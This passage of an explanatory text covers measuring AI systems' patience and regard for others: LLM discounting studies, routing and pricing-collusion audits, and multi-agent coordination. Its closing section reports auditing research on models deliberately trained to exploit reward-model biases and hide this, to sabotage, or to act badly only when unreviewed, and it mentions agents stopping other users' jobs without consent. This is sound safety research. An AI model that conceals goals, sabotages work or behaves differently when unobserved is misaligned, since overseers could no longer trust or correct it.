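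An offer to commit in advance can distinguish the two agents in the gym example. At the start, the agent that values the benefits would agree to a binding plan to exercise, since the plan is worth 1, while the agent that places no value on them would refuse. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps putting off a safety check, a tester could let it schedule an automatic one for next week that would set its task back slightly. If the agent accepts, impatience explains the delays better than a lack of any weight on safety, unless the agent took the offer as a hint about what the tester wanted.

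### Language models and money over time

The most careful measurements of patience in language models come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repeats.

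To turn the choices into a rate, the researchers considered every annual interest rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1. A consistent chooser with a given rate would refuse every sum below some threshold and accept every sum above it. For each rate, the researchers measured the gap between this pattern and the model's choices, and they reported the rate with the smallest gap. The reliability score is 1 minus that gap. In a separate competency test, they told the model which interest rate the user wanted and counted how often it chose correctly.

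The implied rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reliability between 0.75 and 0.98. Newer models tended to be more reliable. All 15 models that took the competency test scored at least 0.94, so misunderstanding interest rates is unlikely to explain their choices. The team also tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the names made no significant difference.

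The rates for single delays show more variety:

| Model | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

A model with exponential discounting and linear value would have the same rate in every column, as GPT-5 nearly does. The falling rates for Gemini 3 Pro Preview could indicate hyperbolic discounting, but Fish and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be allowing for the inconvenience of waiting. A chooser with a true rate of 5% and a fixed cost of $2 for any wait would appear to have a rate of 29% over one month and 5.3% over five years. In one trial, Gemini turned down $105 in a month because the payer might default and $5 was too little for the trouble.

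A high reliability score means that one interest rate summarises the model's choices well, but that rate may not reflect the model's own patience. Fourteen of the 16 rates lie between 3.8% and 7.5%, roughly what a model would produce if it compared each offer with the return on savings or investments.

Other studies found much less orderly choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models at which point in a list of eight questions they would switch to the later payment. They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The implied discount factor could move by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that, and some models, including GPT-4o, moved the wrong way. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model's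 answers were scattered. Even the two models that followed the instruction pose a problem for an auditor. If one sentence can move the discount factor across nearly the whole range, the result depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much money would justify a 60-minute wait for a user, and varied the user's country. For European countries, the average was $6.30 with GLM-5.2 and $20.70 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral Large 3 gave averages between $9 and $18 under two wordings, and the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries under a third. These sums measure the price of an hour of waiting, which is a cost in itself, so converting them into discount rates would be a mistake.

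A discount rate is meaningless if choices don't respond to delay in the right direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁·delay + b₂·premium)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the premium is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. A system that discounts should have a negative b₁, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, longer delays required smaller premiums. No standard discounting model predicts this, because exponential and hyperbolic curves both fall with time, and so does the more flexible constant-sensitivity curve that *Theory as data compression* compares with them. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, though it discounted little over short delays.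 Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested did not fit normal discounting, but all were small open models.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard human questionnaire. The models' hyperbolic k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for humans. Even with a k eight times below the human figure, $100 now would be equivalent to about $129 in six months. For the models in *EconEvals*, the equivalent was typically $102 to $106. The two studies used different models and different questions, so it isn't clear which causes the gap. Step-by-step reasoning also made one small model more impatient and another more patient.

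A further test by the same team shows that a model can appear patient because it has failed to understand the choice. The test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the first option could pay out in time. A version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the six-month option 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

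### From questions about money to long tasks

It is still unclear whether these answers predict how an agent behaves over a long task. Fish and colleagues regard their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether a 5% rate carries over to other settings. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work.

There are good reasons to doubt that a model's answers to questions about sooner and later payments closely match how it weighs later consequences when acting as an agent. The questions state both the delay and the amount, whereas an agent has to notice later consequences itself. Both payments also go to the user, so the questions don't test how the model treats later harm to other people. And an agent's habits may come from training that ignored anything that happened after each task ended, which a question about next year's money would not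 reveal. The money tests can still help rule out some inferences. If a model can't tell that a ten-year payment will miss a five-year deadline, its failure to avoid a distant harm is weak evidence of how much weight it gives later consequences.

A more direct test would measure patience and concern for later harm within the task. Suppose a coding agent has to convert a batch of files and can first take ten steps to write a script that saves two steps per file. Writing the script reduces the total number of steps if there are more than five files. An agent that writes it only when there are at least 20 is either discounting its later steps or treating the script as unreliable.

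The tester could set up a program whose log files will eventually fill the disk and crash a customer's service. The agent can prevent the crash with three extra steps, and a note in the folder gives the logs' growth rate. In one version the crash comes an hour before the grader's final check, and in another it comes an hour after. An agent that discounts the future should treat the two versions almost identically, because the delays are almost the same. If it prevents only the crash before the check, discounting can't explain the difference, and the agent is acting as if harm after the check had no weight. If it prevents neither, the tester can make the crash immediate to see whether discounting was the reason.

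## Testing whether a system weighs effects on others in a shared system

A van that stops in a busy lane delays other drivers within minutes, so the weight the delivery dispatcher gives to later costs has almost no bearing on how it treats them. The size of the delay depends on how crowded the road already is. An extra car adds a little time to hundreds of trips on a full road but delays nobody on an empty one. To estimate how much weight an AI system gives to these network effects, an observer therefore has to know how the shared system responds to each decision.

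### The two-road example

Imagine a navigation app that routes every driver from one town to another. The ring road always takes an hour. The bridge is more direct but gets congested, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

If the app gives each driver the fastest route and ignores the delay that driver causes others, everyone ends up on the bridge. While anyone is still on the ring road, the bridge takes less than an hour, so the next driver saves time by switching. Once they have all switched, the bridge takes an hour too, so the average trip takes an hour.

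An app that counts the delays fully would send only half the drivers over the bridge. The average trip takes

x·x + (1 − x)·1

hours, which is lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.75. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, call the selfish split the user equilibrium and the best split the system optimum. The ratio of the two averages, here 4/3, is the price of anarchy.

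Intermediate weights give intermediate splits. A driver who takes the bridge spends x hours on it, and also slows everyone else there, which adds another x hours to their trips in total. If the app gives other people's time a weight of t, it keeps sending drivers over the bridge until

x + t·x = 1, so x = 1/(1 + t)

An observer who finds 80% of drivers on the bridge would infer that t is 0.25, meaning that the app gives up one minute of a customer's time to spare other drivers four minutes.

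### What the observer has to know about the roads

This estimate requires the slope of the bridge's travel time as well as the travel time itself. In general,

t = (time saved by taking the bridge) / (share on the bridge × slope)

With 80% of drivers on it, the bridge saves 0.2 hours, and each further 1% of drivers adds 0.6 minutes (a slope of 1), so the weight t is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the bridge were close to jamming and each further 1% added 2.4 minutes instead, the same travel times and split would imply a weight of only about 0.06.

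The volume of traffic matters too. On a quiet morning with half as many drivers, the bridge takes at most 30 minutes. Everyone then takes it for any weight t from 0 to 1, so a record of quiet mornings contains no information about t.

Even an observer who knows all this could be wrong about who or what produced the split. At least three other explanations fit 80%, and in all of them the app gives strangers' time no weight:

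- A fifth of the drivers don't use the app and take the ring road out of habit.
- The bridge has a toll that drivers value at 12 minutes, and the app takes tolls into account.
- Four rival apps each serve a quarter of the drivers, and each minimises the total travel time of its own customers.

In the last case, each app sends 20% of all drivers over the bridge. Moving one more customer there saves that customer 0.2 hours but delays the app's other customers on the bridge by a total of 0.2 hours, so no app can reduce its customers' total travel time by changing its split. The apps count congestion only when it delays their own customers.

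An observer can separate these explanations by changing the conditions. If traffic rises by a quarter and a fifth of drivers still keep to the ring road, a selfish app fills the bridge until crossing it takes 60 minutes, while an app that routes everyone with a weight of 0.25 keeps the crossing at 48. Removing the toll shows whether the toll explains the app's routing. If the app protects only its own customers, its apparent weight should fall almost to zero on a crowded road where it has hardly any.

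### Route regret in Singapore

In real road networks, nobody knows how steeply travel time rises with traffic on every road. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, point out that calculating the best possible traffic pattern requires the number of trips between every pair of places and a travel-time curve for every road. They instead measured how much time each traveller could have saved, which is simpler.

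Their data came from Singaporean students who carried sensors for up to four days. The team compared each student's morning trip with the fastest trip by a student who lived within about 400 metres, left in the same 20-minute window, went to the same school and used the same kind of transport. They call the difference imitation-regret. Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median imitation-regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips averaging about 29 minutes.

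If everyone took the fastest route, regret would be close to zero. In the two-road example with a weight of 0.25, a fifth of drivers would have a regret of 12 minutes, because the app sends them on the slower road to reduce delays for the others. But regret has many other causes. Monnot and colleagues suggest that students may not know the fastest route, or may prefer one that is cheaper, better air-conditioned or shared with friends. If the regret came from consideration for other travellers, it should be larger where the faster road is more easily congested, but an average can't show whether it is.

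Low regret can also be misleading, because the measure includes only routes that somebody in the group used. If an app sent a whole neighbourhood down the same slow road, everyone's regret would be about zero.

Overall efficiency is no better as a guide to weights, because drivers can be completely selfish even when the price of anarchy is near 1. Recorded trips in Singapore took 1.34 times as long as they would have in light traffic. No routing plan can beat empty roads, so 1.34 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy there. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, put the figure between 1.11 and 1.22. With ten times the traffic in the two-road example, trips average 60 minutes under selfish routing and 58.5 under the best routing, because nearly everyone has to use the ring road either way.

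### Why equal travel times are weak evidence

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models an app that recommends the faster of two routes. Some drivers use the app, and the rest split between the routes in fixed proportions. App users follow the noisy choice rule, with travel time as the cost. The more closely they comply, the closer the traffic comes to a state in which the routes in use take equally long. When compliance is high, widespread use of the app tends to increase the average travel time. It can also leave some traffic queuing at the entrance, even though the two routes together have room for it.

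Toso and colleagues designed the app in their model to ignore congestion imposed on others, so the model shows what that omission would look like but not whether real apps have it. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) used recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox in simulated cities. As more drivers followed them, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, the services reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or reversed as use grew. These results could come from apps that give congestion no weight or from apps that can't predict the congestion they will cause.

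Selfish routing produces equal travel times, but an app that counts the delay drivers impose on others can produce them too. Suppose one road takes x hours and another takes 2y hours, where x and y are the shares of drivers on each. Whatever weight the app gives to other people's time, it sends two thirds of drivers down the first road, and both roads take 40 minutes. On these roads the delay a driver imposes on others always equals the driver's own travel time, so counting it in full doubles the total for each road and leaves the split of drivers unchanged. Equal times are evidence that an app ignores this delay only if, at those times, the delay differs between the roads.

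Other drivers can also hide how much weight an app gives to congestion. Suppose traffic on the two original roads is a quarter heavier than at first, so that selfish routing fills the bridge until it takes an hour to cross. If an app with a tenth of the drivers gives full weight to congestion and sends all its customers round the ring road, other drivers take the space they leave and the bridge still takes an hour.

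A tester should therefore examine the app's recommendations instead of the traffic. A simulation could offer the app two versions of a choice between a 52-minute road and a 50-minute road. The 52-minute road is always empty, while the 50-minute road is long and empty in one version and short and crowded in the other. One more car on the crowded road adds a total of 20 minutes to the trips of people who don't use the app. An app that gives this delay no weight recommends the 50-minute road in both versions. An app that gives it more than 0.1 times the weight of its user's time recommends the 52-minute road only when the other road is crowded, provided its data include the delay.

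Google Research describes a related experiment on live traffic in 10 US cities, published in *Nature Cities*. The team modified Google Maps to steer some trips from preselected roads onto alternatives with similar travel times, and driving speeds improved across the cities. The unmodified app had therefore not been making route changes that could reduce congestion with little added travel time. This suggests that it acted as if other drivers' delays had little or no weight, but it may just have had no forecast of the benefit.

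### Sellers that should ignore their rivals

When companies compete on price, however, an auditor hopes to find that a pricing algorithm gives rivals' profits no weight, because customers gain when each seller pursues its own profit and undercuts the others.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example with two sellers, here called Ash and Birch. Supplying the product costs Ash 0.1 and Birch 0.2. Each buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither is worth its price. If both sellers maximise their own profit, Ash charges about 0.50 and Birch about 0.55. If they collude, the prices rise to about 0.60 and 0.66.

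Suppose Ash charges 0.60 and Birch 0.65. Ash earns an average of 0.169 per buyer, but would earn about 0.176 by cutting its price to 0.50. The price of 0.60 is almost exactly what Ash would choose if it counted Birch's profit as heavily as its own. The audit looks for this kind of forgone profit.

Hartline and colleagues measure it with calibrated regret. Let u_t(p) = (p − c)·x_t(p) be the seller's profit in round t at price p, where c is its cost and x_t(p) is the demand at that price. Then

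calibrated regret = max over σ of the average of u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)

where p_t is the price the seller posted and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. For example, σ might replace every 0.60 with 0.50 and leave every 0.30 alone. If the seller is maximising its own profit, no such rule should help much, and the regret should shrink towards zero as the algorithm learns.

A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's record with charging one fixed price in every round, so it fails to detect some collusion. Suppose Ash can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Ash charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, while Birch always charges 0.66. No single price would earn Ash more, because Ash would lose the benefit of telling buyers apart. But Ash would earn more by replacing every 0.66 with 0.60, so its calibrated regret is positive.

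### The data the audit needs

In each round, an auditor sees demand only at the price the seller posted. The original audit therefore needs the probability the algorithm gave to each price, the price it drew, and the resulting demand for every round. If the algorithm posts 0.50 with a probability of one in twenty, the audit multiplies the demand it observes at 0.50 by twenty and enters zero for 0.50 in the other rounds. The average of these values over many rounds is an unbiased estimate of demand at 0.50.

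The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost either, so they calculate regret for every cost in a plausible range and keep the lowest result. They then add a margin of error, which is large if the algorithm rarely tries some prices, and pass the seller if the total is at most twice a chosen target.

This method works only if the algorithm has some chance of posting every price, and a seller might have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove this requirement. For a price that the algorithm never posts, their audit assumes the highest demand consistent with the data. Demand doesn't rise with price, so demand at 3.00 can't exceed demand at 2.99. If the seller never posts any lower price either, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought. A seller passes if its regret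 is low even under these pessimistic assumptions, so a competitive seller can fail because its record contains too little information.

The refined audit also needs a great deal of data. Its guarantee holds once the number of rounds reaches

2·log(2k²/α)·(k·p_max/r)²·(1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, r the target regret, π the smallest probability given to any price in use, and 1 − α the confidence level. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a smallest probability of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 290 million rounds. A seller might need fewer in practice, but the 2025 paper accepts that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

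### What passing the audit shows

A pass shows that the seller's prices are close to the most profitable ones for some cost in the range, given the information the prices reveal, but that cost may not be the real one. Ash's price of 0.60 is the best response to Birch's 0.65 if Ash's cost is about 0.26 and it gives Birch's profit no weight. Ash would also choose 0.60 if its cost were 0.1 and it gave Birch's profit full weight. An auditor who accepts costs up to 0.3 can't tell these two cases apart.

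Hartline and colleagues found that ordinary learning software can end up in this position. They ran 100 simulations of the two sellers using Q-learning, each lasting a million rounds. Most runs settled at 0.60 and 0.65. At Ash's true cost, the estimated regret was about 0.012, which would fail a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, which would pass. An auditor therefore has to investigate the seller's real costs before relying on a pass.

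The Q-learning sellers received no reward for each other's profits, yet they acted as if those profits had weight. Their prices rose because the algorithm does not account for changes in its rival's behaviour, and so misestimates the value of each price. A failed audit therefore does not prove an intention to collude. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test catches both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and algorithms that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, which responds to each price cut with another. Regulators may want to rule out both, since good algorithms that pass are available to any seller.

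A seller that expects rivals to retaliate against a price cut has another reason to keep its price high. Its objective may include only its own future profit, like that of the feed that protects its users only because unhappy ones leave. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) look for such threats directly. Their auditor queries pricing policies that have stopped learning and maps how each combination of prices leads to the next. Certain features of this map, such as how many paths run through a single point, correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion among Q-learning sellers. An auditor could then run the algorithm against a rival whose price never changes, long enough for the algorithm to learn this. If it then cuts its price, the expected retaliation was probably keeping the price high.

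### How much weight agents give to a partner

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the choices of language-model agents in shared decisions to estimate how much weight the agents give a partner. They gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B cautious, neutral or bold personas and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

Each player picked one of nine locations, where higher numbers brought larger rewards and a greater risk of attack by a predator. After practising alone, players worked in pairs. Each predicted the partner's choice and then made its own, and the pair went to the midpoint. In the fitted model, the value of a location is

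w·(closeness to the partner's predicted choice) + (1 − w)·(the player's own preference)

with a different form for negative w, where the player moves away from the partner. The average w was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for the people, and 42% of the agents had a w of zero or less.

The value of w measures how far a player moves towards the choice it expects its partner to make. An agent might do that to accommodate its partner's taste for risk, or because it thinks the partner knows more about the predator. The two players in a pair always received equal payoffs, so w is not the weight a player puts on its partner's payoff.

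A w of zero also does not mark the selfish choice. Suppose an agent wants the pair to go to location 4 and expects its partner to pick 6. A selfish agent that understands the midpoint rule would pick 2 to bring the pair to 4. An agent with a w of zero picks 4, and the pair ends up at 5. That agent may be ignoring its partner altogether, including the partner's effect on its own result.

The agents and the people also reached similar compromises in different ways. People moved further when they were further from their partner, and they responded to the partner's last move. The agents responded only weakly to the distance and showed no detectable response to the last move. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, so other models may behave differently. To measure how much weight an agent gives its partner's payoffs, a tester could make an attack take 10 points from the partner in one version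 and 40 in another, keep the agent's own loss at 10, and tell the agent about the difference.

### When a group of agents does badly

Poor results from a group are not enough to show that its members ignore one another. In the two-road example, suppose each car has its own agent, and every agent gives full weight to other drivers' time. They all read the same report that the bridge was empty yesterday, so they all take the bridge. The average trip takes an hour, the same as if they were selfish.

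*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a remedy for this kind of crowding. Groups of nine agents requested resources for jobs, and a group could complete at most eight. Giving each agent in a group a different number, instead of giving all nine the same one, raised the average from 5.12 to 7.25 completed jobs for the model Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 for Gemini. The same 24 numbers appeared equally often in both conditions, and the overall share of requests for the most popular option hardly changed, so the agents' general preferences stayed the same and the different numbers helped them spread out within each group. The result doesn't show that the agents cared about each other, because an agent that wants only its own job done also gains by avoiding a crowd. A third model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever the numbers.

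*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, one agent serving all users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the four settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last row shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who lost a slot.

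| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Unread messages caused much of the trouble. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. If an agent hasn't read a request, its order doesn't show how much weight it gives that request. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read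 its messages, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

Agents that had the request in view still honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time, so unread messages don't explain every failure. The agents may have given the other user's wishes too little weight, or struggled to reconcile the request with everyone else's.

With the computing budget, larger teams scored lower. Paliskara and colleagues link this especially to spending on work that the agents never finished, and also to late starts and agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. In the merge queue, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's priority order worked about as well as adding a lead. The success of both remedies suggests that the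 agents lacked a shared plan, but agents that gave other users no weight might also follow a plan if told to.

Behaviour towards individual peers can also mislead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents sometimes stopped less important jobs. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. That lowered the team's score, but an agent that gave the routine patient a large weight would do the same.

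A coordinator sees every request and has the job of serving everyone, and a team member differs on both counts, so the performance gap between a coordinator and a team can't show which difference is responsible. A tester could separate the two by adding an agent that works for one user but sees every request and has sole control of the budget. If this agent does as well as the coordinator, the teams' problem was mostly coordination.

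If the agent does badly, the tester can measure how much weight it gives to the other users. The agent's own user has a minor job, and cancelling it would free enough of the budget for a colleague's job. The tester raises the importance of the colleague's job from trivial to critical. An agent that never cancels acts as if the colleague's loss had no weight, but it may believe that it has no authority to give up its user's share. A second version, in which the user allows the agent to cancel the job at its own discretion, would test that.

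## How well auditors recover objectives that were planted on purpose

An auditor who concludes that a deployed agent gives no weight to other users' losses can rarely check this, because nobody has a list of the agent's true weights. Researchers therefore train a model to have a goal or habit they choose, called a planted objective, and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The share of audits that succeed shows how well the methods work. Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues similarly checked their reward-recovery algorithms against known rewards, but they chose the behaviour that the algorithms worked from, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model first has to find behaviour that reveals its objective.

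### A model with a secret goal

In a well-known 2025 test, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

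Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases. The model also came to exploit the other five more often, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, they had another AI interrogate the model, and trained the model to prefer answers that kept the goal secret.

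After that last stage, the rebuilt model's answers revealed almost nothing about its goal. The team had it write the user's next message instead of its own, and had it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. Both methods had exposed the goal before the concealment training but failed afterwards. On the original model, they had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The team also examined the rebuilt model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias. The team didn't run a new game, so they don't know whether this feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

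People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the game instead. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the goal. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

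An auditing game in which every model has something to hide can't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a model that doesn't. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, therefore included two models that were not trained to sabotage Anthropic's work alongside three that were. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using test conversations from an automated agent. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. An auditor looking for an omitted cost could miss the evidence in the same way if only a few conversations force a choice between avoiding the cost and completing the task. The saboteurs were also easier to catch in one respect, because nobody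 had trained them to hide.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models at once. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a particular setting, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

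Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate their behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method uses examples of good answers to an interrogator, and the stronger one adds confessions as examples to avoid. Before this training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

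The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The team repeated each audit 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
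| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker concealment, and in 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment. On these conversation-trained models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone.

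Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read summaries describing a model that grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, and concluded that the model was flattering its users.

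A low success rate may also reflect a poor version of a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty tool with one that alters the model's activity differently and uses new example data. On the document-trained models, success rose from 35–39% to 83–91%, about as high as with the best tool in the original comparison.

### Reading a failed audit

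An auditor may fail to find a planted objective because the model rarely acts on it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, before using them in their own experiments. They registered two criteria in advance. On prompts designed to bring out its documented behaviour, a model had to show that behaviour more than half the time. It also had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

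Only seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia. A model could fail because it seldom showed its behaviour or because ordinary Qwen3-14B showed it nearly as often, and in either case an auditor could reasonably have reported nothing unusual. An auditor who finds the behaviour in five of the 13 models has a success rate of 38%, but if all five are among the seven that passed, the auditor has found 71% of the behaviours that were clearly there.

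This doesn't overturn AuditBench's main results, which come from the larger Llama models. All 56 of those models showed their planted behaviour more than untrained Llama did, though this is a weaker test than the one Kane and colleagues used. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models by chat alone, so training seems to have instilled these behaviours better in those models.

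Planting can damage a model in other ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same planted habit about 71% of the time. One still chatted normally, while the other had begun to repeat itself. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, turned up words related to the habit more often in the healthy model. Across 19 models, the lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a deployed one. The opposite error is also possible, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces that make a planted habit easier to find than a natural one.

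An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring if the method usually finds what is hidden. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden bad habit, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 22% of such habits, as on AuditBench's hardest models, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. If it finds 87%, as the best tool did on one group of document-trained models, the chance falls to 12%. The auditor of a new model doesn't know which figure applies. Nor can the auditor get a false-alarm rate from AuditBench, since all of its models have something planted in them.

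### Why a missing cost is harder to find

A planted habit adds something to a model's behaviour. If somebody trained the delivery dispatcher to send every van past a certain café, the detours would show up in the first day's routes. A dispatcher that gives no weight to disturbing the street has no such added behaviour, and the omission shows only on mornings when avoiding the disturbance would take longer.

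Several of AuditBench's best tools also work by getting a model to repeat traces of its training. For instance, the agent exposed the model that flatters Anthropic researchers by having it write users' messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. If a dispatcher's training never mentioned residents, the dispatcher would have no such messages to repeat, and a search of its training data would find nothing about residents. Even then, finding nothing would be weak evidence that its objective leaves them out, because a language model may have learned to consider residents from other text long before.

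The five planted models built by Kane and colleagues come closer to omitted costs. One answers practical questions without mentioning a danger that the user has described, and another recommends a quick fix that is worse in the long run. Each does so only when its instructions imply that nobody will review the answer. For each model, the team trained a control that always behaves well. They could not distinguish the planted models from the controls using ten standard prompting attacks designed to make a model reveal its hidden pattern.

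Kane and colleagues' own method trains each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. With 5% of the parameters updated, the method told apart the models in all five pairs. It also told apart the seven AuditBench models that passed the check from ordinary Qwen3-14B. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

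Even a clear result would not show that the first model gives danger no weight. It warns users when it expects a review, so it may have learned a rule about when to leave warnings out. The model also gives up almost nothing by adding a warning, so to measure the weight, a tester would have to make the warning compete with something, for example by limiting the response to 40 words when the answer itself needs most of them.

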